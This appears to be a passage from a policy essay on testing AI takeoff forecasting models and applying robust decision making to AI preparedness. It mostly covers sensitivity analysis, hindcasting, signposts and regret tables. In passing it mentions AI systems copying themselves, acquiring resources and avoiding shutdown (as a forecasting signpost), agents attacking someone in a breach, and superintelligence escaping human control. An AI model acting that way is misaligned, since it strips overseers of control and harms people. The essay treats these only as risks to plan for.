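A critic can begin by running the published code with the published inputs and comparing the results with the text. Through checks like this, titotal found a graph on the *AI 2027* website that had not come from the model. If the results match, the modellers described their model accurately, but the model may still be bad.

The critic can then ask where each input came from. The economist Li Gan makes this fairly easy in two papers from November 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing for a commercial prize, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause. Both use the same takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months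 and carries a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control over AI.

Both numbers come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, and Gan labels them as judgments. A table in each paper separates borrowed judgments from his own assumptions and from values he fitted to make the model match a target.

The table helps a reader see which apparent results are really inputs. In the racing paper, Gan set the strength of the reward for arriving early so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research and finish in 18 months. The comparison with a common rule, however, is a result of the model. If all three companies had to use the research share that was best for them jointly, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

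Tracing inputs also uncovers shared sources. The 18-month figure appears in the AI Futures Project's example and in both of Gan's papers, but all three contain the same judgment, so they don't independently support it. The pause paper also takes from the project the estimates that the second country is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These judgments may be right, but tracing them shows that little evidence supports them so far.

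### Changing the numbers

A sensitivity analysis can start with an extreme value for which the right answer is obvious. In Gan's racing model, if safety research taught people nothing, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of danger, so nobody should want to slow down. The model gives this result when Gan sets the yield of safety research to zero.

Less extreme changes to a model show which conclusions depend on which numbers. In the racing model, companies go too fast because arriving early improves their chance of winning the prize, and because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, since the rest falls on the others. Gan calculates how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule would close if arriving early no longer improved a company's chance of winning.

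| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed removed first | 91% of the gap | 69% of the gap |
| Reward for speed removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order of removing the two causes affects how much of the gap each one explains, because their effects multiply. Removing only the reward for speed cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. Making each company count all the danger it creates, while keeping the reward, cuts it to 33 per cent, which leaves much less for the reward to explain. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of the borrowed 75, the reward's average share of the gap falls below half.

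In the pause paper, the two countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. The second country would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated two years later. With less warning, both sides have to pay for more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Gan calculates the last month in which both would still want to keep the agreement.

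| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worth starting |

The borrowed 18-month figure hardly affects the result, while the cost of monitoring can determine whether there is an agreement. That cost is one of Gan's illustrative values, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control. Researchers should first try to measure the inputs that strongly affect the result but have no evidence behind them.

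This table doesn't use the 75 per cent figure, because Gan assumed milder risks for the table of 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. When he used the risks that his takeoff model implies, the agreement worked only from about month 6 to month 10, because before month 6 a race was so dangerous that the leader's threat to resume one was not believable. When he lowered the 75 per cent to 25, the agreement lasted about three days.

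A sensitivity analysis also depends on how widely the modeller varies the inputs. Gan calls a 36-month takeoff a slow case, but he also cites AI Futures Model forecasts in which the slowest tenth of outcomes take longer than that to cover the same stretch of progress. They take at least 3.6 years in one forecast and at least 15.5 years in another.

Knowing where a model stops working is also useful. The racing model can't reproduce the assumed speed if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. He expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable. But someone who puts that risk at 8 per cent can't use this version of the model.

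### Changing the rules

All these reruns keep the same equations, so they can't show whether the equations are right. To test the model's structure, the modeller has to change a rule.

In the pause paper's main version, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other. Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause by both countries is 7 per cent, and doubling the length of takeoff raises it to 26 per cent. Gan also tries a rule under which each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff. With the original takeoff length, this raises the chance from 7 to 79 per cent. Someone who varied only the numbers, and not the rule, might therefore have concluded that a two-year pause was fairly safe.

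Gan also assumes that a country that cheats gains something valuable just by overtaking its paused rival. In his simulation, the leader restarts and still completes its takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, the second country would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and the limit of 18.9 months would no longer follow. Gan points this out, and also notes that he treats the growth of computing power as fixed, although a pause could change how much people invest in chips. If they bought fewer, the agreement could last longer.

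Structural tests can't cover everything, because nobody can list every rule that might be wrong. A modeller can at least pick the two or three rules that critics dispute most and publish the results under each version of those rules.

### Predicting the past

Modellers can also test a model by hindcasting, which means fitting it to older data and checking whether it predicts more recent data they held back. In early 2025 the leading AI model on METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend by nine months gives about two and a half hours. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours.

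The simple trend therefore failed this test. A steady doubling every four months would have passed, but so would several accelerating curves. As with titotal's rival curves, the test can't distinguish between them. Ord's argument about finite data implies that no hindcast could show that a curve goes on to infinity.

A wrong model can also easily pass a hindcast by luck. If each wrong model has a 10 per cent chance of fitting the hidden data, a team that tries 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits. The modellers also know what happened, so they may unintentionally choose an equation that suits it. They can reduce this problem by reporting every version they tried. They should also use the older data as they stood at the time, because METR later rescored many of the earlier AI models.

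Gan's models can't be tested this way because they begin at a milestone that no AI system has clearly reached, but misuse models could be. A modeller could enter the benchmark scores of 2024's AI systems into a ransomware model and compare the predicted losses with those that police and insurers recorded in 2025. Arrests or better backups might also explain a poor match, but predicting a tenfold rise when losses barely changed would cast serious doubt on the model.

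### Building it again

Independent teams can test a model in three increasingly demanding ways. They can rerun its code, which catches little beyond missing files. They can write new code from the published description, which exposes steps the description leaves out. They can also build a different model to answer the same question, which tests the original model's structure as long as they don't take their inputs from the original team.

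Competing groups have refined models in weather forecasting and macroeconomics for decades, but AI forecasting has had little such competition. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Their main example is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, partly by comparing the computing power available for training with what the human brain uses. Critics examined its central assumptions, but few people built competing models.

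The RAND researchers recommend replicating Biological Anchors and similar models, paying people to construct scenarios in which the leading forecasts fail, and keeping a public record of what each model assumes. A reader could use the record to trace a ten-year gap between two forecasts to, say, different assumptions about spending.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, and people directed, checked and revised it. The reviewers caught invented references, wrong dates and overstated claims, and each co-author checked every citation. These checks protect well against false citations, but less well against a false claim that nobody has done something, because there is no citation to check and the researchers say their review was not systematic. RAND's claim is a little too strong in at least one case, since titotal did look for errors in the code behind *AI 2027*. He did this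 as a volunteer, which tends to support RAND's complaint about the lack of investment.

Language models raise another problem for replication. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check his algebra and write his code, then checked the output himself. If a second team asked Claude to rebuild his model, both versions could contain the same mistake.

### Choosing what to watch

The last test is whether a model's early predictions come true, as in the grading of *AI 2027*. This test takes the longest, so it should use predictions on which rival models differ. A signpost is an observable event chosen in advance to test a model this way or to trigger a decision.

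Suppose an analyst has a fast model and a slow model, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fast one is right. She picks an event that the fast model gives an 80 per cent chance of happening by next summer and the slow model gives 40 per cent. If it happens, her belief in the fast model should rise to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.4}\approx 0.46$$

If the slow model had given the event a 70 per cent probability, her belief in the fast model would rise only to 33 per cent. The event would be poor evidence for either model because both gave it a high probability. She would learn more if it didn't happen, because her belief in the fast model would then fall to 22 per cent.

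Several good signposts together can be strong evidence. If three independent events, each twice as likely under the fast model, all happened, her belief would rise from 30 to 77 per cent. If they were three benchmarks that always rise together, they would count as only one event, and her belief should rise only to 46 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is right. An event with a probability of 2 per cent under the fast model and 1 per cent under the slow one would also raise her belief in the fast model to 46 per cent. But because the event was unlikely under both models, she ought to suspect that both are wrong and look for a third.

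Many popular indicators are weak signposts by this standard. Sarma and colleagues note that people expect benchmark scores to keep rising whether or not they think current methods are enough to reach AGI. The two groups differ more over whether larger models will handle problems unlike anything in their training. The share of AI research done by AI is a better signpost for takeoff, but more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace, in which case a slow-takeoff model would also predict a rising share.

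For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion barely changed either figure. The groups also looked for good signposts, meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

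The two groups were much closer in their long-run forecasts. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which takeoff models are supposed to help with.

### Keeping score

Scoring early predictions requires reliable measurements, and benchmarks are often unreliable. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was supposed to stay difficult. The best score rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and the test could then hardly separate the leading models. When researchers removed an answer option from its questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. A forecaster who predicted a high score could therefore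 be right because the answers had leaked.

The modellers also have to preserve what they predicted. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. This is good practice only if critics can score each old version separately, because otherwise a team that keeps revising its forecast can always look nearly right.

Older AI forecasts have a poor record. Among the 95 that Armstrong and Sotala collected, expert predictions looked much like non-expert ones, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it. It doesn't show that today's dates are wrong, since most of the predictions were informal and few had a precise definition of success.

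Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on short-term questions. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected AI to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

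The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a larger tournament that it ran in 2022. On four AI questions that it later scored, the subject experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, and it happened in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

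Correcting for this by predicting faster change in every forecast would be a mistake. Superforecasters did worst on the mathematics benchmarks but came closest on the laboratory trial with novices, where most people expected too much. They seem to forecast well only when change is slow, so their record doesn't indicate whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

Individual scenarios have mixed records. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. By mid-2026, AI's performance on knowledge work and the growth in computing power were roughly on track, and investment was ahead of his projections. He was wrong that openly available models would fade, since the best of them were only months behind the leading private models, but he was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay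 private. His deadlines for AGI and for a government-run AGI project had not passed, and it was too early to judge his claims about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

A grade can also change quickly. In March 2026, Jamie Harris estimated that AI revenue was at most about $60 billion a year, well short of the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner had sketched. By late September, Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue alone was close to $70 billion a year.

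In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo predicted technology much better than society. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models at the time. He was too cautious about the board game Diplomacy. He expected AI to play it as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of players in an online league in 2022.

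People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 essay partly because its predictions did well, and nobody has scored many of the other scenarios written that year. If 50 people had each written a scenario with a 5 per cent chance of getting the technology right by luck, two or three would look impressive now. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are better evidence of his skill, because critics began watching them before the results were known.

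Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants in its tournament who expected a long-term catastrophe had been about as accurate on short-term questions as those who dismissed the risk.

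## How can decisions be made when no model is trusted?

Officials who must decide how much to prepare for takeoff can't wait until modellers agree. In traditional policy analysis, analysts choose a model, put probabilities on its inputs and recommend the plan that does best on average. This process stalls if they can't agree on a model, and if they agree on a wrong one, they may recommend a plan that works only in the future they expected.

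In the early 1990s, three analysts at RAND encountered this problem while working on different subjects. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper were working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, as Lempert and Popper recall, wanted to know how imperfect computer models could help a government prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

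*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. Modellers can combine what they know into a single model and use it to predict. In exploratory modelling, they instead run many versions, each based on different guesses, to learn what would follow if those guesses were right. The takeoff equation with *r* at 1.1 may be a poor prediction, but planners can still use it to learn what a plan would have to cope with if *r* were 1.1.

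### Looking for the worlds in which a plan fails

Robust decision making uses exploratory modelling to choose between plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls a plan robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

1. The analysts list the candidate plans, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the ways in which these might be connected.
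2. They run every plan through hundreds or even millions of different futures.
3. They take a promising plan, have the computer search for futures in which it does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those futures, and search again.
5. When revisions stop helping, they tell the decision-makers which futures the plan still can't handle.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this approach on a century of economic growth and environmental damage. No plan with fixed policies was robust. They then tried plans that set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted policy to meet them, but used a computer to find futures in which these did badly too. The most promising plan, which let policymakers miss a target if meeting it cost too much, did well in most futures by four measures of success. The analysts then asked colleagues to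 invent surprises and tested the plan against those.

### Lima's water

Lima, Peru, gets about six millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, treatment plants and tunnels, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. It had based its plans on recent trends in demand and on past climate.

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the projects in 300 futures. Yearly demand in 2040 ranged from 730 to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with 855 million at the time, and monthly river flows ranged from 60 per cent below past levels to 90 per cent above. The researchers ran each future twice, once with and once without three projects that faced legal or environmental obstacles. The utility counted a plan as successful if it met at least 90 per cent of demand in 90 per cent of months.

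Without new projects, the system failed once demand passed about 920 million cubic metres. With all 14, it could meet the utility's own forecast of 1,125 million unless the rivers shrank a lot. But ten of the projects were just as reliable and cost a quarter less. One of the reservoirs reduced the city's supply in some dry futures, because it took water that a river could have delivered sooner through a treatment plant.

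The researchers turned these results into a sequence of decisions. Three projects costing $794 million would be useful however demand, river flow and the legal obstacles turned out, so the utility could start them at once. Its next steps depended on whether two of the difficult projects proved feasible. After that, it would watch demand and river flow and build more only if it had to.

Kalra and colleagues report that their own study helped the utility postpone less urgent projects, win support from regulators and budget agencies, and pay more attention to reducing demand. The saving of more than $600 million is relative to planned spending. The study also had a large gap because, at the utility's request, it covered only ways to increase supply, although in many futures no combination of the 14 projects was enough.

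The Lima team varied the inputs to a single water model, which was reasonable because nobody disputes that a reservoir can't release more water than it receives. AI planners have no model they trust as much, so they would have to vary the equations too. For example, they could test the same plan with Ord's standard equation, his *A* log *A* version and a model in which scarce compute limits research. If the plan failed only when *r* was above 1 and compute didn't limit research, officials would know that the plan depended on those two conditions not occurring together, without having to decide which equation was right.

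### Three plans in three worlds

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, a measure they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. It is the difference between how a plan does in a given world and how the best available plan would have done there. For losses,

$$\text{regret} = \text{loss from this plan} - \text{smallest loss from any plan in that world}$$

Suppose a government can act early, with strict licensing and a large safety programme now, or wait until serious harm appears. It can also prepare in stages, building testing, monitoring and legal powers now and delaying the expensive measures until there is more evidence. The losses below are invented and combine money spent with harm suffered. Regrets are in brackets.

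| Plan | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 20 (0) | 15 (3) | 15 (15) | 15 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 20 (8) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 30 (10) | 12 (0) | 5 (5) | 10 |

Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan in only one of the three worlds. A government that compared only the largest loss under each plan would act early, because 20 is less than 30. Acting early has a higher maximum regret than staging because regret also includes what acting early would waste if AI stopped improving.

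A government willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses instead. Let *p* be the chance of a fast takeoff, with the rest split equally between the other two worlds. The expected losses are

$$\text{act early: } 15+5p \qquad \text{staged: } 8.5+21.5p$$

Staged preparation has a lower expected loss than acting early when *p* is below about 39 per cent, and a higher one when *p* is above that. Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 7 per cent and a plateau is very likely.

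The result is also sensitive to the assumed losses. If staged preparation lost 60 in the fast world because the later stages came too late, its largest regret would be 40, compared with 15 for acting early. Acting early would also have the lower expected loss once *p* passed 14 per cent, instead of 39. Staging has the smallest maximum regret only while its loss in the fast world stays below 35, which leaves little room for error.

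Acting early would also be the best choice by regret if the loss from it in the plateau world were less than 10. People who work on AI risk disagree about the size of this loss. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive and that people should spread their work across short and long timelines. In the comments, one reader expected work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if timelines turned out to be long. Another was sceptical, because Anthropic and other companies use the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify what they do.

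### Assumptions, hedges and triggers

Staged preparation needs rules for when to move to the next stage. One way to write them is assumption-based planning, which James Dewar developed at RAND and the US Army has used. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, includes it among the methods that robust decision making combines. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and ask which could fail. They then look for shaping actions, which make a failure less likely; hedging actions, which limit the damage if one happens; and signposts, which indicate that one is happening.

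For example, a government's plan for AI accidents might assume that a company will notice when its systems attack someone. In July's breach, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. As a shaping action, the government could require companies to keep detailed logs of what their agents do. As a hedge, it could give a public agency the staff and legal powers to investigate without the company's help. If another victim discovered an attack before the developer did, that would be a signpost that the assumption was failing.

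Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments first separate policies that are useful on any AI timeline from those that make sense only on some. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on a short timeline, and the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on a long one. Officials should say openly which of their policies depend on a particular timeline, and set conditions for revisiting them.

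The RAND researchers would use different evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, before companies release them, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but the systems that deliver it need to be prepared earlier, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work.

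Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider a long timeline if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. They also warn against committing to a fixed response when such an indicator is reached. AI has already passed professional exams and topped benchmarks that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them.

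This caution makes sense for unreliable measures such as benchmark scores. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, the discussion can use up the time the trigger was meant to save. A government could make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as doubling the number of inspectors, and require ministers to decide on expensive ones within a month.

### Does a trigger leave enough time?

Suppose a government starts work on new safeguards when the AI time horizon reaches one working week, and wants them in place before it reaches a working year of 50 weeks. That takes 5.6 doublings. If each takes seven months, as in the long-run trend, the government has 40 months. At the recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it has 20. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it has 16. A government that needs two years to pass a law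 and hire staff will be late in both faster cases.

It could choose an earlier trigger. To get two years' warning if AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have to act when the horizon reached about 20 hours. If doublings then took seven months, it would have acted almost four years ahead. An earlier trigger makes staged preparation more expensive and more like acting early. For much of 2026, both triggers were also above the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, so nobody could have been sure whether AI had reached them.

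Responding faster avoids some of this. If the government had already drafted the rules, trained the inspectors and secured the legal powers, it might need only six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it could then wait until the horizon reached about 16 weeks. Triggers also need the same testing as plans. A follow-up study, the World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), examined the triggers in the utility's drought plan and tested the plan against a range of future droughts.

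The invented losses can be used to calculate how reliable a trigger would have to be. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 25 per cent chance, and if it happens, staged preparation loses 30 if the trigger works in time and 60 if it doesn't. Staged preparation then has a lower expected loss than acting early only if the trigger has at least a 68 per cent chance of working in time.

If takeoff lasted a few weeks, no trigger would help much, because only existing safeguards would matter. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready under credible forecasters' shortest timelines. They conclude that governments should start now with whatever they can finish quickly. They also want governments to track several indicators continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow.

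### Who chooses the worlds?

Robust decision making still depends on the analyst's judgment. If the analyst in the example had left out a plateau as implausible, acting early would have had a largest regret of 3, compared with 10 for staged preparation. Leaving a world out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but the omission is easier to overlook.

The recommendation also depends on which plans are on the list, even plans that nobody would choose on regret. Suppose someone adds such a plan, a crash programme that loses 5 in the fast world and 60 in each of the others. It lowers the smallest possible loss in the fast world from 20 to 5. This raises the largest regret for staged preparation from 10 to 25, while the figure for acting early stays at 15, so acting early becomes the recommended plan.

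Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't varied enough. They would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one, since analysts can later remove any future that decides the result but doesn't stand up to scrutiny. They also bring in people who disagree, and use the computer to search for failures that a plan's supporters might prefer not to find. These steps help, but the computer can still only search futures that the model's equations can produce.

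A recent proposal for US AI strategy shows how much can depend on which worlds are considered. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. This strategy is robust if the country can ride out every plausible course. But someone who thinks that superintelligence would escape human control would add a world in which the only good plan is to stop it from being built.

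### Can worst cases justify any expense?

Planners often argue that too little preparation would be far worse than too much. Sarma and colleagues think this argument, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending, because anyone can defend one more precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The harm from overpreparing is harder to see. Rules can favour large companies over new ones, restrict AI tools that people use for defence, and discourage research without anyone knowing what it would have found.

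Regret reduces this problem by counting wasted effort, but doesn't solve it. Suppose a precaution costs 400 in every world and prevents a loss of 1,000 in a world with a one-in-a-million chance. The largest regret is 400 with the precaution and 600 without it, so the rule recommends spending 400 to avoid an expected loss of 0.001. Savage himself described faults of this kind. He also noted that the rule gives a view the same weight however few people hold it, so a single participant who insists on an extreme world can determine the result.

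Lempert and colleagues use regret to find the scenarios in which a plan fails, then leave people to decide which of them are worth guarding against. A plan can also limit its own cost. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a "safety valve" for climate policy that keeps emissions falling without letting the cost get too high. A law on AI could similarly relax its testing requirements if they delayed low-risk products by more than a few months. But this could relax the requirements just when the danger is greatest, so the law would need to keep them in place for systems that had failed a safety test.

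### The case for rough probabilities

A supporter of expected value would say that the government's choice implies probabilities even if it states none. If the government accepts the losses in the table and cares about the average result, choosing staged preparation over acting early means treating a fast takeoff as less than 39 per cent likely, with the remaining probability split equally across the other scenarios. Stating a rough figure lets others challenge it and lets the government respond to evidence, whereas the regrets in the table stay the same whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent. A government dividing its money between AI, pandemics and floods also needs some idea of how likely each one is.

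*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that organisations often can't reduce what they know to an agreed model or a set of probabilities, so methods that need these at the start are of limited use to them. A rough figure can also look more certain than it is once it is in a spreadsheet. If half a committee puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 2 per cent and the other half puts it at 70 per cent, the average of 36 per cent would favour staged preparation, but the members who said 70 would have good reason to reject that choice.

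The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and recommend asking how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the example, an official who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 35 per cent can both support staged preparation without settling their disagreement. If the second official's figure were 50 per cent, they would have to argue about it, but they would know that the choice depended on whether the chance was above 39 per cent.

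The officials might also disagree about the losses. Scoring each plan with a single number in each world means weighing deaths against lost growth and one country's security against another's, and probabilities can't settle those weights. The 2003 study instead scored every plan by several measures of success and looked for one that did tolerably well on all of them. When no plan does, the officials have to choose whose losses count for more.
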